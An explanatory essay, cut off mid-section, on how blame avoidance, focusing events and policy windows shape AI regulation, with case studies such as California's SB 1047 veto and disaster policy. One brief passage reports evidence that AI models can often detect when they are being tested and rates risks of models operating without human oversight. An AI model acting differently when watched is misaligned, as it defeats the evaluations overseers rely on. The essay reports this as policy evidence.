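# How blame avoidance and focusing events shape the timing and form of AI regulation

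## What do blame avoidance, focusing events and policy windows mean?

Blame avoidance, focusing events and policy windows are political science concepts used to explain when governments act and what form their rules take. *Blame avoidance* refers to officials' efforts to avoid being held responsible for losses. A *focusing event* is a sudden, uncommon event, such as a large oil spill, that does harm or reveals possible greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a major change can pass.

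Political scientists developed these ideas by studying older subjects such as pensions, health care, transport and earthquakes. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, lawmakers in many countries have proposed rules for artificial intelligence (AI). A few proposals have passed quickly, while many others have stalled. Governments may wait until something alarming happens, as a common explanation holds, but that explanation leaves out what officials stand to gain or lose by acting.

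### The fear of blame

The study of blame avoidance starts with *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986), which argues that politicians care mainly about avoiding blame for unpopular actions and only secondarily about getting credit for popular ones. Earlier work on the US Congress had focused on *credit claiming*, in which officials try to win recognition for benefits. For example, a member of Congress might secure money for a bridge and then attend the ribbon-cutting.

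He attributes this to voters' *negativity bias*, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Suppose a reform gives $100 each to 60 voters out of 100 and takes $100 each from the other 40. The group gains $2,000 overall. But if voters weigh a lost dollar twice as heavily as a gained one when they judge their representatives, the gains count for 6,000 and the losses for 8,000, so the politician who backed the reform loses more support than they gain. The factor of two is only an illustration, and any factor above 1.5 would give the same result in this example.

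Weaver described several strategies that politicians use in response. They can limit the agenda by keeping a painful choice from coming to a vote, as when a party leader never schedules a debate on the retirement age. They can find a scapegoat, as new governments do when they blame their predecessors for a deficit. They can pass the buck, as the US Congress did in the late 1980s when it let an independent commission choose which military bases to close and kept only the power to reject the whole list. Or they can jump on the bandwagon, Weaver's term for switching to the popular side. In 1988 Congress gave older Americans extra insurance against large medical bills. Pensioners protested against the surcharge that paid for it, and a year later many members who had voted for the benefit voted to repeal it.

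Weaver also expected politicians to give up power over a decision to avoid the blame for it, even where the power would have brought them credit. For example, Congress used to raise Social Security payments by separate votes, which members could boast about at home. In 1972 it tied future payments to prices, so increases now happen automatically and nobody has to vote against one.

Weaver defended the claim by arguing that survival comes before everything else an official might want: "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, accept this but add that officials respond to the threat they perceive, which may differ from the actual one. A government with wide support, or one whose part in a decision is hard to trace, can pass an unpopular measure without much worry. *On credit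 and blame* (2017), a research note, argues that scholars often invoke credit claiming and blame avoidance without defining either clearly, and that they study blame too much from the official's side and too little from the public's. The criticism is fair, because fear of blame can explain a bold law, a weak law or no law at all, so it is only useful where we can say in advance which to expect.

### Before the blame and after it

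In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood sorts ways of avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies, or "spin", shape what the public sees. For example, a minister calls a failure bad luck, or publishes the figures on a busy news day. Agency strategies change who is responsible. Officials who must decide whether to release dangerous prisoners early, for example, often have a commission of experts back up the decision. Policy strategies change the decision itself, for instance by arranging for benefits to come early and burdens to come late or be spread thinly. Hood does not think all of this is bad, because blame games can help the public find out who was responsible for what.

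Hinterleitner and Sager divide blame avoidance by its timing. *Anticipatory blame avoidance* covers the steps officials take before a blameworthy event, and *reactive blame avoidance* covers those they take once blame has begun. They compare the first to Machiavelli's fox, which recognises traps and tries not to get caught, and the second to his lion, which frightens wolves and fights in the open.

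In their model, something goes wrong in an official's area, such as a prisoner on parole committing a crime. With probability *p* it becomes a public scandal, and if it does, the official loses their job or reputation with probability *q*. The official's risk is therefore *p* × *q*. Officials can lower *p* in advance by making decisions less visible, and they can lower *q* in advance by delegating decisions, so that they can blame someone else. After the scandal breaks, *p* is 1, and the official can only try to lower *q*.

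An official who hides or delegates a decision to avoid blame gets no praise if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect officials to invest most in anticipatory defences where crises are frequent and tempers high, and to leave quieter fields open for credit claiming. Once under attack, officials no longer face this trade-off and put every available resource into defending themselves. But they have fewer tools by then, because a new agency or an automatic formula takes time to set up, and the public has little reason to trust one created by a minister already under attack. They are left mostly with persuasion, along with inquiries, the demotion of subordinates and what Hinterleitner and Sager call symbolic reforms.

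Whether blame avoidance succeeds depends on what the public believes. People assign blame only if they believe that somebody has suffered a loss or harm and that a particular person or body is responsible. A dramatic event convinces them of the harm. Whether they hold a particular person or body responsible varies with the structure of government. In the United States, Germany and Switzerland, regional governments hold many powers, so more officials are involved in any failure than in the more centralised United Kingdom, and it is harder to blame one person at the top.

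Deflecting blame may also be a mistake. In experiments with stylised and real crises, Miller and Reeves found in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* that citizens thought better of an executive who accepted responsibility than of one who deflected it, because they saw the first as a stronger leader. Executives did better still if the crisis never happened. The finding is compatible with Weaver's account, since officials may deflect blame because they believe it works, but it is a reason not to assume that avoiding blame always benefits them.

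Hinterleitner and Sager point out that anticipatory blame avoidance is hard to study because, if it works, no scandal follows and there is nothing to observe. Finding that a commission shielded a minister from blame does not show that the minister set it up for that purpose. Hinterleitner and Sager suggest comparing fields that differ in their risk of blame, or tracing an institution back to the decisions that created it. Both methods are slow, and many claims about officials' hidden motives use neither.

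### Events that focus attention

The usual definition of a focusing event comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who set out its conditions in a 1998 article. The event must be sudden, like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska in March 1989, which was on television within days. The same amount of oil leaking from many small boats over ten years would not qualify. The event must also be uncommon. Road crashes kill far more people than air crashes, but they happen every day and seldom prompt debate about new laws. It must do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant released little radiation but showed Americans that a reactor core could melt. The harm must fall mainly on a particular place or community of interest, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at about the same time.

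The last condition, that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, connects Birkland's focusing events to Weaver's blame-avoiding politicians. Officials who hear of a problem before the public does can limit the agenda, because they have time to keep the problem quiet, refer it to a committee or settle on a story. When everyone hears at once, they cannot, and groups that have long demanded action get a hearing at a time their opponents did not choose.

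Not every event that fits the definition of a focusing event has the expected effect. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on the concept, notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different fields. It also says that they lead to new policy through attention to the problem and evidence that policymakers have learned something. Birkland's counts of congressional hearings after disasters varied considerably by type of disaster.

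The definition fits some AI cases less neatly. A *capability demonstration* is a release, test or announcement that shows what an AI system can do, without itself being an accident. One example is the release of a *frontier model*, which is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or intrudes where nobody had allowed it to go. An incident can qualify as a focusing event because of the damage it does, but a capability demonstration can qualify only through the clause about possible greater harm, and it rarely has a victim or a place. People who work on AI safety use the term *warning shot* for an event short of catastrophe that makes extreme future risk believable. Both demonstrations and incidents can be warning shots, though people can disagree about whether a given one is.

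### Windows and waves of attention

An alarming event gives officials a problem but not a law to pass. The best-known account of how problems and proposals come together is John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in their survey of the research that grew out of it, explain that Kingdon wanted to account for policymaking where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. He described three largely independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing that government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and argue over proposals, often for years and without a particular crisis in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window is an opportunity to join all three streams.

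One of Kingdon's cases concerned American health care. Around 1970 medical costs were rising fast, and Richard Nixon's administration wanted its own health initiative. Paul Ellwood, a physician, had an idea ready, based on group practices that had for decades charged members a fixed fee in advance. He renamed such plans health maintenance organisations and persuaded the administration to take them up. Congress passed a law to promote them in 1973. Kingdon's term for someone like Ellwood is a *policy entrepreneur*, a person or group that promotes a proposal and uses a policy window to get it adopted. This case involved no disaster. Focusing events can open windows, but windows also open when a new government takes office or an old law is due to expire.

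Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a proposal usually has to exist before a policy window opens, because attention often lurches to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them. A law passed soon after a crisis will therefore often be one that somebody had already written, perhaps for a somewhat different problem.

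In his 1972 essay on the environment, "Up and Down with Ecology", the economist Anthony Downs offered an explanation for why policy windows close. He thought that public interest in many domestic problems passes through five stages. First, the problem exists but only experts and the people it hurts pay attention. Second, the public becomes alarmed about the problem and optimistic that the country can solve it. Third, people realise how much they would have to spend or give up to make real progress. Fourth, interest gradually declines. In the fifth, "post-problem" stage, the public has moved on to something else, though the agencies and programmes set up to deal with the problem may carry on.

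Downs relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and mid-1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy field had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67 per cent of the changes came in the 1970s. Activity fell after the peak but did not return to its old level. In the five fields they singled out, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. In commerce, replacements rose from 38 per cent of changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

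The result is less solid than it sounds. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but Peters and Hogwood's table shows 16 housing changes in the 1930s and an average of about 16 a decade from the 1950s on, which is no rise. They also acknowledge that a government can reorganise an agency without changing what it does. Still, the pattern fits Downs's remark that problems that have been through the cycle get more lasting attention than problems that have not.

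Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones also took a long view, in a collection of studies that typically follow one area of American policy, or one institution of government, over about fifty years. They found long periods of small adjustment broken by abrupt and sometimes drastic change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. Their classic American example is nuclear power, which a small circle of officials and companies ran with little interference for two decades, until critics, courts and regulators intervened within a few years in the 1970s. Part of the explanation is that legislatures and newspapers can attend to only a few subjects at once. Signs of trouble accumulate without effect until something draws attention to the subject, and the response is then larger than the latest news would justify.

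### How an event turns into a rule

Research on blame and research on events developed largely separately, but Hinterleitner and Sager draw one connection between them, which is that a focusing event creates the situation in which officials must protect themselves. *Blame games in the political sphere*, a book on political controversies, describes officeholders in this situation as usually taken by surprise and forced to respond at once and in public, with a lot to lose and little to gain.

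Fear of blame can lead a legislator to oppose a new safety rule before an accident and support one afterwards. Before an accident, doing nothing is safe because nobody has suffered a visible loss that the legislator could be blamed for failing to prevent. Voting for the rule is risky because the companies that must pay for it know who voted for it. After an accident, people ask who could have prevented the loss, so inaction becomes the blameworthy choice and the legislator looks for something to support. Fear of blame also affects how legislators write the rule, because each provision has its own opponents, who will blame whoever put it there.

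Officials may pass a law after an accident for reasons other than avoiding blame. They may have learned that the old rules were inadequate, or they may see a chance to claim credit. The law's timing alone cannot show which motive was at work, but its contents can help. A rule that comes mainly from learning should address the cause of the accident, while one meant mainly to protect officials should be easy to announce, with burdens that fall late, or on people who will not notice or cannot complain.

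The timing and form of regulation need not have the same explanation. Timing is about when officials act and whether it took an event to move them. Form is about which instrument lawmakers choose, such as a ban, a disclosure duty, a licence, an audit, a voluntary framework or an emergency power, and who must act under it. The theory does not clearly predict form. Hinterleitner and Sager expect officials to set up independent regulators above all in crisis-prone fields, where blame is most likely. But Lavertu's *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (2013), a study of significant US statutes from 1947 to 1992, found more delegation to agencies on subjects that usually draw little public attention. Both could be true if legislators delegate quietly in advance and write the details themselves when the public is watching, but this is a guess that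 Lavertu's correlation does not establish.

*Durability* is whether a rule stays in law, whether officials enforce it, and whether it still changes conduct after public attention has moved on. The legislator's calculation can then reverse a second time. As people forget the accident, legislators run less risk of seeming to have done too little, while companies still bear the cost of the rule and complain about it. Repeal is the most visible way to satisfy the companies and therefore the riskiest, because another accident would expose those who voted for it to blame. Cutting the inspectors' budget has much the same effect and seldom makes the news.

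## How does fear of blame affect when officials act?

If doing nothing is safe for officials before an accident but risky after one, we would expect them to spend too little on prevention and a good deal on response. American disaster policy is a good test of this because federal records show government spending on both in every county, and almost every county reports its presidential vote.

### Prevention and votes

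Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in some 3,100 counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers whose crops had failed, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties that had received more of either in the three years before an election. Their method compares each county with itself at other elections and subtracts changes that affected the whole country in a given year, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican does not distort the result.

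When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had an estimated effect close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness spending prevented far more damage than it cost. A 1 per cent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for every dollar. Because flood defences last for years, Healy and Malhotra also added up the savings in later cycles. Allowing for interest at 4 per cent a year and wear at 6 per cent, the total was about $15 per dollar. They point out that this is an average. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, the best project it now turns down would save somewhat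 less. Still, the government had plenty of room to spend more on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

Voters ignore preparedness spending that saves them a lot, perhaps because it rarely pays them directly. The delay in benefits doesn't seem to be the reason, because projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes either. Relief spending won votes when it went to individuals, but not when it went to local governments, for example to clear debris. Preparedness nearly always pays for things that everyone shares, so voters may be rewarding the payments they receive rather than good disaster management. An AI safety rule may win few votes for the same reason, since it protects people without paying them.

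Healy and Malhotra's study shows that officials get no credit for prevention, but not that voters blame them for neglecting it. In the same data, disaster damage had no statistically clear effect on the vote for the president's party. Blame appears mainly in the interviews, where officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency said the shift towards relief came about partly because critics had concentrated on the government's failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

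Living through disasters may not correct this. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university summary of research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel, people oppose preparedness spending because they know little about its advantages, not because they have been spared disasters. If so, voters can want help after a disaster without becoming more supportive of prevention.

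### A model of expected blame

A small model makes the timing clearer. Suppose that an official faces

expected blame = *p* × *a* × *L*

where *p* is the official's estimate of the chance that serious harm occurs while they are in office, *a* is the chance that the public holds them responsible if it does, and *L* is the political loss they then suffer, fixed here at 100 points of support. Hinterleitner and Sager's calculation begins once something has gone wrong, while this one begins with the chance that it will. Each rule also has a political cost, in angry companies and lost donations. A purely self-interested official adopts a rule only if it cuts expected blame by more than it costs.

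In this example with invented numbers, an effective rule reduces the chance of harm by a fifth and subtracts 4 points. A merely visible rule, such as a duty to publish a safety statement that nobody checks, doesn't change the chance of harm and subtracts 1.5 points. The official can point to either rule afterwards, so both reduce *a*.

| Situation | *p* | *a* | Expected blame | Cost of rule | Gain over waiting |
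|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an event, no rule | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Before an event, effective rule | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | −2.9 |
| Before an event, visible rule | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| After an event, no rule | 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| After an event, effective rule | 0.24 | 0.3 | 7.2 | 4 | 12.8 |
| After an event, visible rule | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

Before the event, the official does best by waiting. Expected blame is only 1.5, so a rule whose downside for the official is 1.5 or more can't leave the official better off, even if it removes the danger altogether. After the event, expected blame is 16 times as high, and both rules leave the official much better off than waiting. The event has changed what the official believes about the danger and how many people are watching, even if it hasn't made the world more dangerous.

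The official also slightly prefers the visible rule. It cuts expected blame by 15 points merely because the official has done something. The effective rule's reduction in danger cuts blame by only another 1.8 points, and its burden is 2.5 points larger. This preference would reverse if the effective rule cut the danger by 30 per cent instead of 20, or if the public could tell the two rules apart and blamed officials less for choosing the better one. The result about timing is much more robust, because it depends only on expected blame being small beforehand and large afterwards.

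A warning can have some of the same effect as an accident. Suppose experts persuade the official that the chance of harm is 0.1 rather than 0.05, while the public remains uninterested and *a* stays at 0.3. The visible rule now scores half a point better than waiting, while the effective rule still scores 1.8 points worse. A warning that persuades the official but not the public may therefore produce the visible rule rather than the effective one.

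The model leaves out several factors. Some officials want to prevent harm whether or not anyone would blame them, and some want credit for acting. The harm may not occur until a successor is in office. Each member of a legislature may prefer that someone else go first, and a rule must be drafted before anyone can pass it. Adopting a rule may even increase *a*, since whoever sets up a safety agency will have to answer for its failures. Nobody knows *p* for AI, so officials can usually find a respectable expert to support whichever value suits them.

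Officials may therefore do little about a danger they know of while the public remains unaware of it. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, found this pattern in American asbestos policy. The US Bureau of Mines told a company in 1932 that asbestos dust was among the most dangerous dusts people breathe. In 1941 a naval medical officer wrote that he was certain the Navy was not protecting its shipyard workers. About 4.5 million people worked around asbestos in wartime shipyards without any warning. Congress made no major change to asbestos regulation until the 1970s, and in the meantime it subsidised asbestos exploration and production. The Bureau's yearbook did not print the word "asbestosis", the name of the lung disease, until 1964.

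In Twight's account, the public became aware of the dangers of asbestos around 1970. A scientific meeting in 1964 had drawn attention to the cancers, shipyard workers were falling ill after a delay of 20 to 40 years, and their lawsuits were in the news. Politicians could no longer hide the danger, so they began to protect themselves from blame for it. Twight notes that Weaver's theory would have predicted this change some thirty years earlier, soon after officials learned of the danger. A single case cannot rule out other explanations. Peters and Hogwood count a burst of new environmental organisations in the 1970s, and asbestos rules may have been part of that wider expansion. But the long delay between officials learning of the danger and acting on it is hard to explain if they respond mainly to the size of a danger.

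### Blame for acting

Part of a rule's cost in the model is the blame an official expects for adopting it. Suppose a strict rule brings a 10 per cent chance that a large company moves away, and a 40 per cent chance that voters then hold the governor responsible, at a loss of 100 points. The expected loss is 4 points, the cost used for the effective rule above. An official deciding on an AI rule therefore has to weigh the risk of blame for harm the rule might have prevented against the risk of blame for growth it might have driven away.

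Officials who regulate AI are unusually easy to accuse of slowing it down. Companies know at once which rules affect them, while the people a rule would save don't know who they are. National rivalry also makes the accusation easier. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and once politicians have described AI as a race with China, their opponents can blame them for any rule that seems to make the country lose its lead. The charge is hard to refute because nobody can observe how fast American companies would have moved without the rule.

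Officials can also argue for safety on competitive grounds. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that quality or safety failures could undermine the credibility of American AI products just as other countries are deciding whose to adopt. An official who believes this has a reason to regulate early for the sake of growth. But that argument is a weaker defence against blame, because it concerns a loss that has not happened yet.

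### California's veto

The report by Bommasani and colleagues exists because a governor had to choose between these two kinds of blame. In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which applied to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. According to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024), the bill aimed to stop such models from contributing to "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it would have imposed a form of liability on their developers. It would also have required developers to be able to turn off models under their control, and created a state board to oversee them. Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill.

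A governor who receives a bill must sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned, and each choice is on the record. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided whom to regulate. He wrote that computing power and cost are poor guides to risk. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, he argued, so the public could get a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He worried about curtailing innovation, and he began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

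Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He asked for a framework based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities develop. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that on the same day he announced that his administration had enlisted leading experts to help the state.

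Newsom's charge of false security implied that SB 1047 was visible but ineffective. That was unfair, because the bill placed real duties on the companies with the most capable models. His objection to using computing power as the threshold was better founded. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which, as Bommasani and colleagues note, showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before. But a threshold that misses some dangerous models is a reason to widen a law or revise it regularly, not to leave the largest models uncovered in the meantime.

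Newsom could still be blamed after the veto. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". If a catastrophe had followed, journalists could have quoted him. A panel of experts gave Newsom some protection, because he could have answered that he was already having the matter studied.

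Politicians in other countries have appointed inquiries for similar reasons. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2010) compared British crises between 1984 and 2003 that led to an inquiry with a random sample of those that did not. Short-term blame avoidance, media coverage and the government's popularity all strongly influenced whether ministers appointed one. *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries*, a review chapter, also finds that the pattern of blame helps predict whether a government will set up an inquiry.

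It is less clear whether inquiries protect the politicians who appoint them. In *Scything the grass*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007) followed press coverage of 40 British events, 18 of which led to a public inquiry. Coverage faded no faster after ministers appointed an inquiry than it did for events without one. This is evidence against British commentators' frequent accusation that ministers appoint inquiries so that people will forget a problem. His experiment in *If They Get It Right* (2006) also did not support the idea that appointing an inquiry makes a minister look personally uninvolved. Ministers may still appoint inquiries to protect themselves, even if they get less protection than they expect.

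Sulitzeanu-Kenan studied inquiries into past events, and his definition excludes bodies that advise on future policy. Newsom's panel in California was an advisory body with no accident to investigate. It was led by Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The British findings make it reasonable to suspect that Newsom wanted cover from blame, but they cannot establish that he did.

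The panel's actions are a better test of Newsom's motives. If he had wanted only delay, one would expect a distant deadline, a bland report and no law at the end. The panel published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto. It took no position on any bill, which suited Newsom after his veto, but some of its conclusions were awkward for him. Bommasani and colleagues argued that good evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. They wrote that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. They also quoted the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts, which describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the danger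 impossible to reduce.

They also reported that the evidence had changed since the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated its models a medium risk in three areas: cybersecurity, the ability to operate without human oversight, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in one test, and there was new evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

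The panel took a position between the governor's and the bill's on thresholds, the question at the centre of the veto. Bommasani and colleagues described thresholds based on computing power or number of users as often imperfect but necessary, and advised the state to keep the ability to change them. Otherwise they favoured measures that would produce information, including public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents. These ideas were not very new, as legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills that would make developers publish safety plans and undergo annual audits. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law about disclosure.

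This looks like both delay and learning. The panel studied a real question, reached conclusions that did not simply flatter the governor, and published them in time for the next legislative session's bills. It also gave him a year in which he could say he was acting, and a form of regulation with fewer opponents than liability. In the model's terms, the year lowered the political cost of a rule while news about AI raised the estimate of *p*, and either change might have been enough for him to sign one. To separate the two effects, we would need to know whether Newsom would have signed a disclosure law in 2024, but the legislature never sent him a standalone disclosure bill.

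The episode is also a problem for the view that politicians act only after disasters, because SB 1047 reached the governor's desk and SB 53 became law without an AI catastrophe. Fear of blame can explain the veto and the choice of a milder rule, but it does not easily explain why legislators spent two years on the subject. Some of them may have expected credit for it or believed that the danger was real.

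### Accepting blame or passing it on

Appointing experts spreads responsibility before anything goes wrong. After a crisis, officials can still try to blame somebody else, but Miller and Reeves found little benefit in doing so. Their experiments showed that the public prefers leaders who accept responsibility. They randomly assigned people, some from a nationally representative US panel, to a leader who claimed the blame, a leader who shifted it, or a control condition. Shifting the blame left the leader's standing no better than in the control condition, and sometimes worse. The pattern held after accounting for the severity of the crisis and party loyalty. But experiments like these leave out what happens afterwards in real politics. Rivals respond to a leader who admits fault, and the admission may come up later in court.

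Deflecting blame may work better when a machine made the mistake. After the German airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose sharply, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can deflect blame onto machines.

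Feier and colleagues had 149 people at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each participant then decided whether their own answers or those of a stand-in would determine another participant's bonus. The stand-in was either another person in the room or an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The participant whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4, and chose an amount for each possible outcome.

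When the answer was right, it made no difference who had given it. When it was wrong, participants gave an average of €1.30 to people who had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 to those who had relied on their own answer. People who delegated to another person received no such leniency, with averages of €0.83 and €0.73, a difference well within chance. Those deciding whether to delegate did not seem to foresee this. Some 56 per cent delegated when they could turn to an algorithm and 46 per cent when they could turn to a person, a difference that could also be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they doubted their own answers.

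The result is suggestive at best. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and only narrowly (*p* = 0.041). The sums were small, and a wrong answer to a puzzle is very different from a wrong decision about someone's benefits. As Feier and colleagues say, the finding needs replication. If it holds up, officials who use AI to make decisions could gain some protection from blame when those decisions go badly. People may also be slower to hold anyone responsible when a company's AI system does harm, including the officials who could have regulated it. That would lower *a* and give those officials another reason to wait.

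### Gains and losses at the polls

Weaver explained blame avoidance by arguing that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Election and poll results do not always support this. In *Risky business?*, Lee, Jensen and colleagues (2020) recorded every change in the law on pensions and unemployment benefits in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014. They classed each change as a cutback or an expansion, then looked at the government's poll support the following year, allowing for the state of the economy and the time since the last election.

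In Britain, a pension cut lowered the government's support by about 1.2 points, and an expansion raised it by about 0.7. A cut to unemployment benefits lowered support by 0.6 points, and an expansion raised it by 2.3. In Denmark, a pension cut lowered support by 0.4 points, and an expansion raised it by 0.9. Lee and colleagues tested whether voters punished cuts more than they rewarded expansions, making two comparisons for each country. Three of the four showed no statistically clear difference. In the fourth, British unemployment benefits, voters rewarded expansions more than they punished cuts. A British government that cut and expanded pensions in the same year had no measurable loss of support in the polls.

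Lee and colleagues do not think that this disproves negativity bias. Governments may cut benefits by technical means that few people notice, such as a new formula for uprating them, and publicize expansions as much as they can. If so, voters could feel losses more keenly than gains and still appear to treat the two alike, because politicians have hidden part of the losses. This explanation is plausible, but it lets almost any result fit Weaver's theory. The study also counts every reform as one event, whether it affects millions of people or a few thousand, and it has an odd result for Denmark, where expanding unemployment benefits was associated with a fall in support.

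The objection does not refute the expected-blame model, which does not assume that voters weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In the model, officials wait because nobody can see the harm that an early rule would prevent. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied did reward gains when they were paid directly. This suggests that officials will also act early when they can show voters who benefits. In the thirty days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks of AI.

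## What have disasters in other fields shown about when new rules follow?

If officials fear blame mainly once something has gone wrong, new rules should tend to follow disasters. Many scholars think they do, and Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call it a commonplace that new regulatory laws come after crises, tragedies or scandals. Examples are easy to collect, but a list of them leaves out the disasters that led to no new law.

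The political scientist Thomas Birkland, whose definition of a focusing event is the usual one, coded witness testimony from congressional hearings on earthquakes and hurricanes (1960 to 1990), oil spills (1968 to 1990) and nuclear accidents (1977 to 1990).

### What witnesses told Congress

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) used witness lists and testimony to study why some disasters change what Congress works on and others do not. The lists show which groups an event has drawn into a debate, and the testimony shows whether they want help with rebuilding, a new law or no change. In the model Birkland set out in a 2005 lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, how much the agenda changes after a disaster depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, how widely people feel the effects, how many people come forward to speak about it, and their attitude to existing policy.

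The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief, but those who discussed earthquakes in general talked mostly about the federal programme for reducing earthquake damage, which Congress created in 1977. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about relief in both cases. They had no comparable programme to discuss, and Congress did not create one for wind damage until 2004, when it copied the earthquake programme.

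Birkland attributes the difference to whether people were ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers had been organising since the San Francisco earthquake of 1906 and had ideas ready. California passed laws on building safety after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and laws on hospitals, fault zones and measuring instruments after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Two of its 1986 laws followed an earthquake in Mexico City. The only hurricane he found with a similar influence on state policy was Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. Few experts were pressing for hurricane rules, and the storms came less often and in scattered places. Hurricane remedies also had more opponents because they often restricted where people could build, whereas making buildings stronger is largely a matter of engineering.

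Nobody causes an earthquake or a hurricane, so witnesses have little to ask for except help and better preparation. After an oil spill, people can blame the oil's owner. Birkland's lecture lists an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference as the stories that competed after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Such stories matter because, as *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains, people who accept that nobody could have foreseen an event attribute it to chance rather than human failings. Oil on a beach makes that defence harder, because viewers can see the damage and already know whose oil it is.

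Nuclear plants also have owners, but the harm at Three Mile Island was intangible and people had already taken sides on nuclear power. Birkland found that the accident led to less concrete results than the Alaskan spill. We can't tell from his comparison which difference mattered more, because it covers only four fields and they differ in many ways at once. Hearings also measure attention, and Congress can hold a hearing much more easily than it can pass a law.

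### Exxon Valdez and the fourteen-year bill

By March 1989, Congress had been trying for fourteen years to write a comprehensive law on oil spills. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones, 1989) is an account by Walter Jones, a sponsor of the bill and chair of the House committee that handled it. The bill would have made spillers liable for damage up to a limit and set up a fund, paid for by the oil industry, to cover costs above that limit. The House passed some version in five Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed.

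The House and Senate disagreed mainly over whether the federal law should override state laws. The House bills would have created one national system, replacing state liability laws and, in most versions, state clean-up funds. The Senate's 1986 bill left state laws in place and set no limit on ships' liability.

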